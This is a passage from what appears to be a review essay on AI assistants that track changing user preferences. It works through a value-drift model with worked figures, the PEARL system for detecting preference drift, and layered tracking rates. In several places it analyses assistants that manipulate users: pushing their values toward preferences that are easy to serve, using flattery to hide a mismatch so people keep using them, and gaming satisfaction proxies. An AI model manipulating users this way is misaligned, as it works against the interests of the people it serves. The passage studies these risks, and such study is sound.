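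Carroll and colleagues treat Yudkowsky's proposal as an example of an objective that privileges one of a person's reward functions over the others. They point out that someone has to decide which one to privilege, and that a system pursuing it can still shift people's preferences away from that function. If Derek's idealised self wanted him to write, the assistant would push him to write poetry even if this made the actual Derek miserable.

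### Following people as they change

At the other extreme, an assistant can update its picture of a person after every interaction. A model by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero at Google DeepMind covers both these assistants and the frozen ones that hold their users back. As before, a person's values V change at each step by α(M − V) + w(E − V), where M is the assistant's picture, E is what suits present circumstances, α is how strongly M pulls on V, and w is how fast the person learns E. The picture M moves a fraction λ of the way toward V.

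Suppose circumstances change steadily, so that E moves by v at every step. After a while V and M move at the same speed. For M to move by v, the person must be ahead of the assistant's picture by v/λ. The assistant therefore pulls the person back by αv/λ at every step. The person's own learning has to make up for this pull and still move them forward by v, so

w × (E − V) = v + αv/λ

and the distance by which the person trails circumstances is

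E − V = v(1 + α/λ) / w

With v = 0.01, w = 0.1 and α = 0.2, this gives:

| Tracking rate λ | Person trails circumstances by | Assistant's picture trails the person by |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.10 | – |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

In the last row, the person still changes, but only a third as fast as circumstances do, so the distance grows by about 0.0067 per step.

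The assistant's picture trails the person by v/λ, which doesn't depend on α, so people can't judge how strongly an assistant is holding them back from how well it seems to know them. In the model, the probability that someone uses the assistant is exp(−5d²), where d is the distance between the person and the picture. At a tracking rate of λ = 0.1, people use it 95% of the time, even though they trail three times as far behind as they would alone. At λ = 0.02, the mismatch is obvious enough that use falls to 29%. Tomašev and colleagues add that flattery can hide the mismatch. If flattery concealed 80% of the squared distance, use would be 78% instead of 29%.

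Their full simulations, with 1,000 people and 60 dimensions of value, followed the same pattern. A stronger pull left people worse adapted to drifting circumstances and slowed their recovery from sudden changes. Recovery times rose sharply when the pull was above 0.25 and the tracking rate was below 0.1. In one test with an extreme change, people whose assistants had a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a pull of 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

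The effect may reach institutions too. In one version of the model, circumstances partly follow what people currently value, with a strength κ. With κ = 0.1 and the other numbers as above, if nobody has an assistant, circumstances change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. The fraction falls to a quarter with assistants that track at 0.1, and to a twelfth with assistants that track at 0.02.

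On these results, the best policy is to track people as fast as possible. But the model assumes that circumstances define the right values for people to hold. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights protections. They also acknowledge that a strong anchor to the past might protect people from harmful change.

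It also leaves out strategic manipulation. The assistant only ever pulls people toward its picture of them, and it never gains by moving them anywhere else. Suppose circumstances stay fixed and something pushes the person's values by 0.02 per step toward preferences that are easy to serve. If the assistant tracks the person at any rate above zero, its picture eventually catches up and its pull disappears. The person settles 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2 away from where they would otherwise be, and the assistant records this as what they want. If the picture is frozen, the record doesn't change and the pull never disappears, so the person settles only 0.02 / (0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.07 away. The pull that limits manipulation here also delays legitimate change.

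Tomašev and colleagues propose an adaptive rule that weakens the pull when a person's values are far from E, the values that suit their circumstances. In their simulation, this freed someone whom a constant pull of 0.8 had trapped. When they weakened only the pull, the assistant's picture of the person's values fell out of date and later drew the person back, so they also made the assistant update its picture faster during the change. But applying the rule requires knowing E, and an assistant that knew which values suited someone would have little need to learn them from that person. In practice, as Tomašev and colleagues say, designers would have to use proxy signals. If the proxy were something like the user's satisfaction, the assistant could affect it and would again have an incentive to manipulate the user.

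### Algorithms that detect drift

A more basic problem is that working systems that track preferences become too confident in old evidence. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) of Amazon's cloud division describe a system that chooses among replies from different language models and receives a rating only for the one it picks. Standard methods of this kind only become more certain as ratings accumulate. A common fix is to discount all old evidence equally, but people rarely change in every respect at once. Someone who used to like short answers and now likes long ones probably still wants them to be accurate.

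PEARL forgets selectively. It keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user, weighting the previous average at 30% and the latest error at 70%. When an error is larger than this average, the system restores some uncertainty about the features of the reply it misjudged and keeps its confidence in the rest. For example, an error of 0.6 when the average is 0.1 triggers this change and raises the average to 0.45. The higher average makes the system try more unfamiliar replies for that user.

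Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on 1,500 people's ratings of replies from 21 language models, and introduced preference changes themselves. With moderate drift, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than always choosing the reply with the best predicted rating, and 2.5 points higher than the best comparable method. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything equally. A model that stopped learning before the change scored 0.480, worse than the 0.537 from choosing at random. This shows how badly a frozen record can perform, although the researchers decided how much people's preferences would change.

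This procedure does not take into account why a preference changed. If the assistant has talked Alice out of caring about her health, her new ratings will produce prediction errors, and the system will adapt to them as it would to a considered decision. Influence that makes people more predictable is even harder to notice, because it reduces the errors that the system uses to detect change. PEARL picks each reply for its immediate rating and for what the system can learn from it, so it has no direct incentive to change people over the long run. But its way of updating the record only keeps up with changing preferences and does not protect the record from manipulation.

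### Different speeds for different preferences

An assistant can track different things about a person at different rates. Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The deeper layers usually change more slowly, so a designer can update the record of them slowly without letting it fall far out of date.

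The formula for the lag shows how much this helps. With w still at 0.1 and α at 0.2, suppose that what suits Alice for dinner changes by 0.01 per step, while the values that suit her change by 0.0001. If the assistant tracks both at a rate of 0.005, her tastes lag 4.1 behind what suits her, but her values lag by only 0.041. Raising the rate for tastes to 0.5 cuts their lag to 0.14, and the rate for values can stay at 0.005.

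Slow tracking also gives people time to notice manipulation. Suppose something abruptly shifts Alice's preferences for ten steps before she recovers. At a rate of 0.5, almost all of the shift enters the assistant's record of her preferences, compared with only about 5% at 0.005. In that time, a company could compare her with people who don't use the assistant, or ask her about the change, before the record changes much. Slow tracking protects her from brief manipulation but not from sustained manipulation, since a shift that lasts a thousand steps enters the record almost completely at either rate.

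The layers also affect one another. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that repeated actions can stabilise commitments and limit later choices, so an assistant that influences what Alice eats every day may in time influence how much she cares about her health. Before each slow update of her values, the company would therefore have to check how much of the change began with the assistant's meal suggestions.
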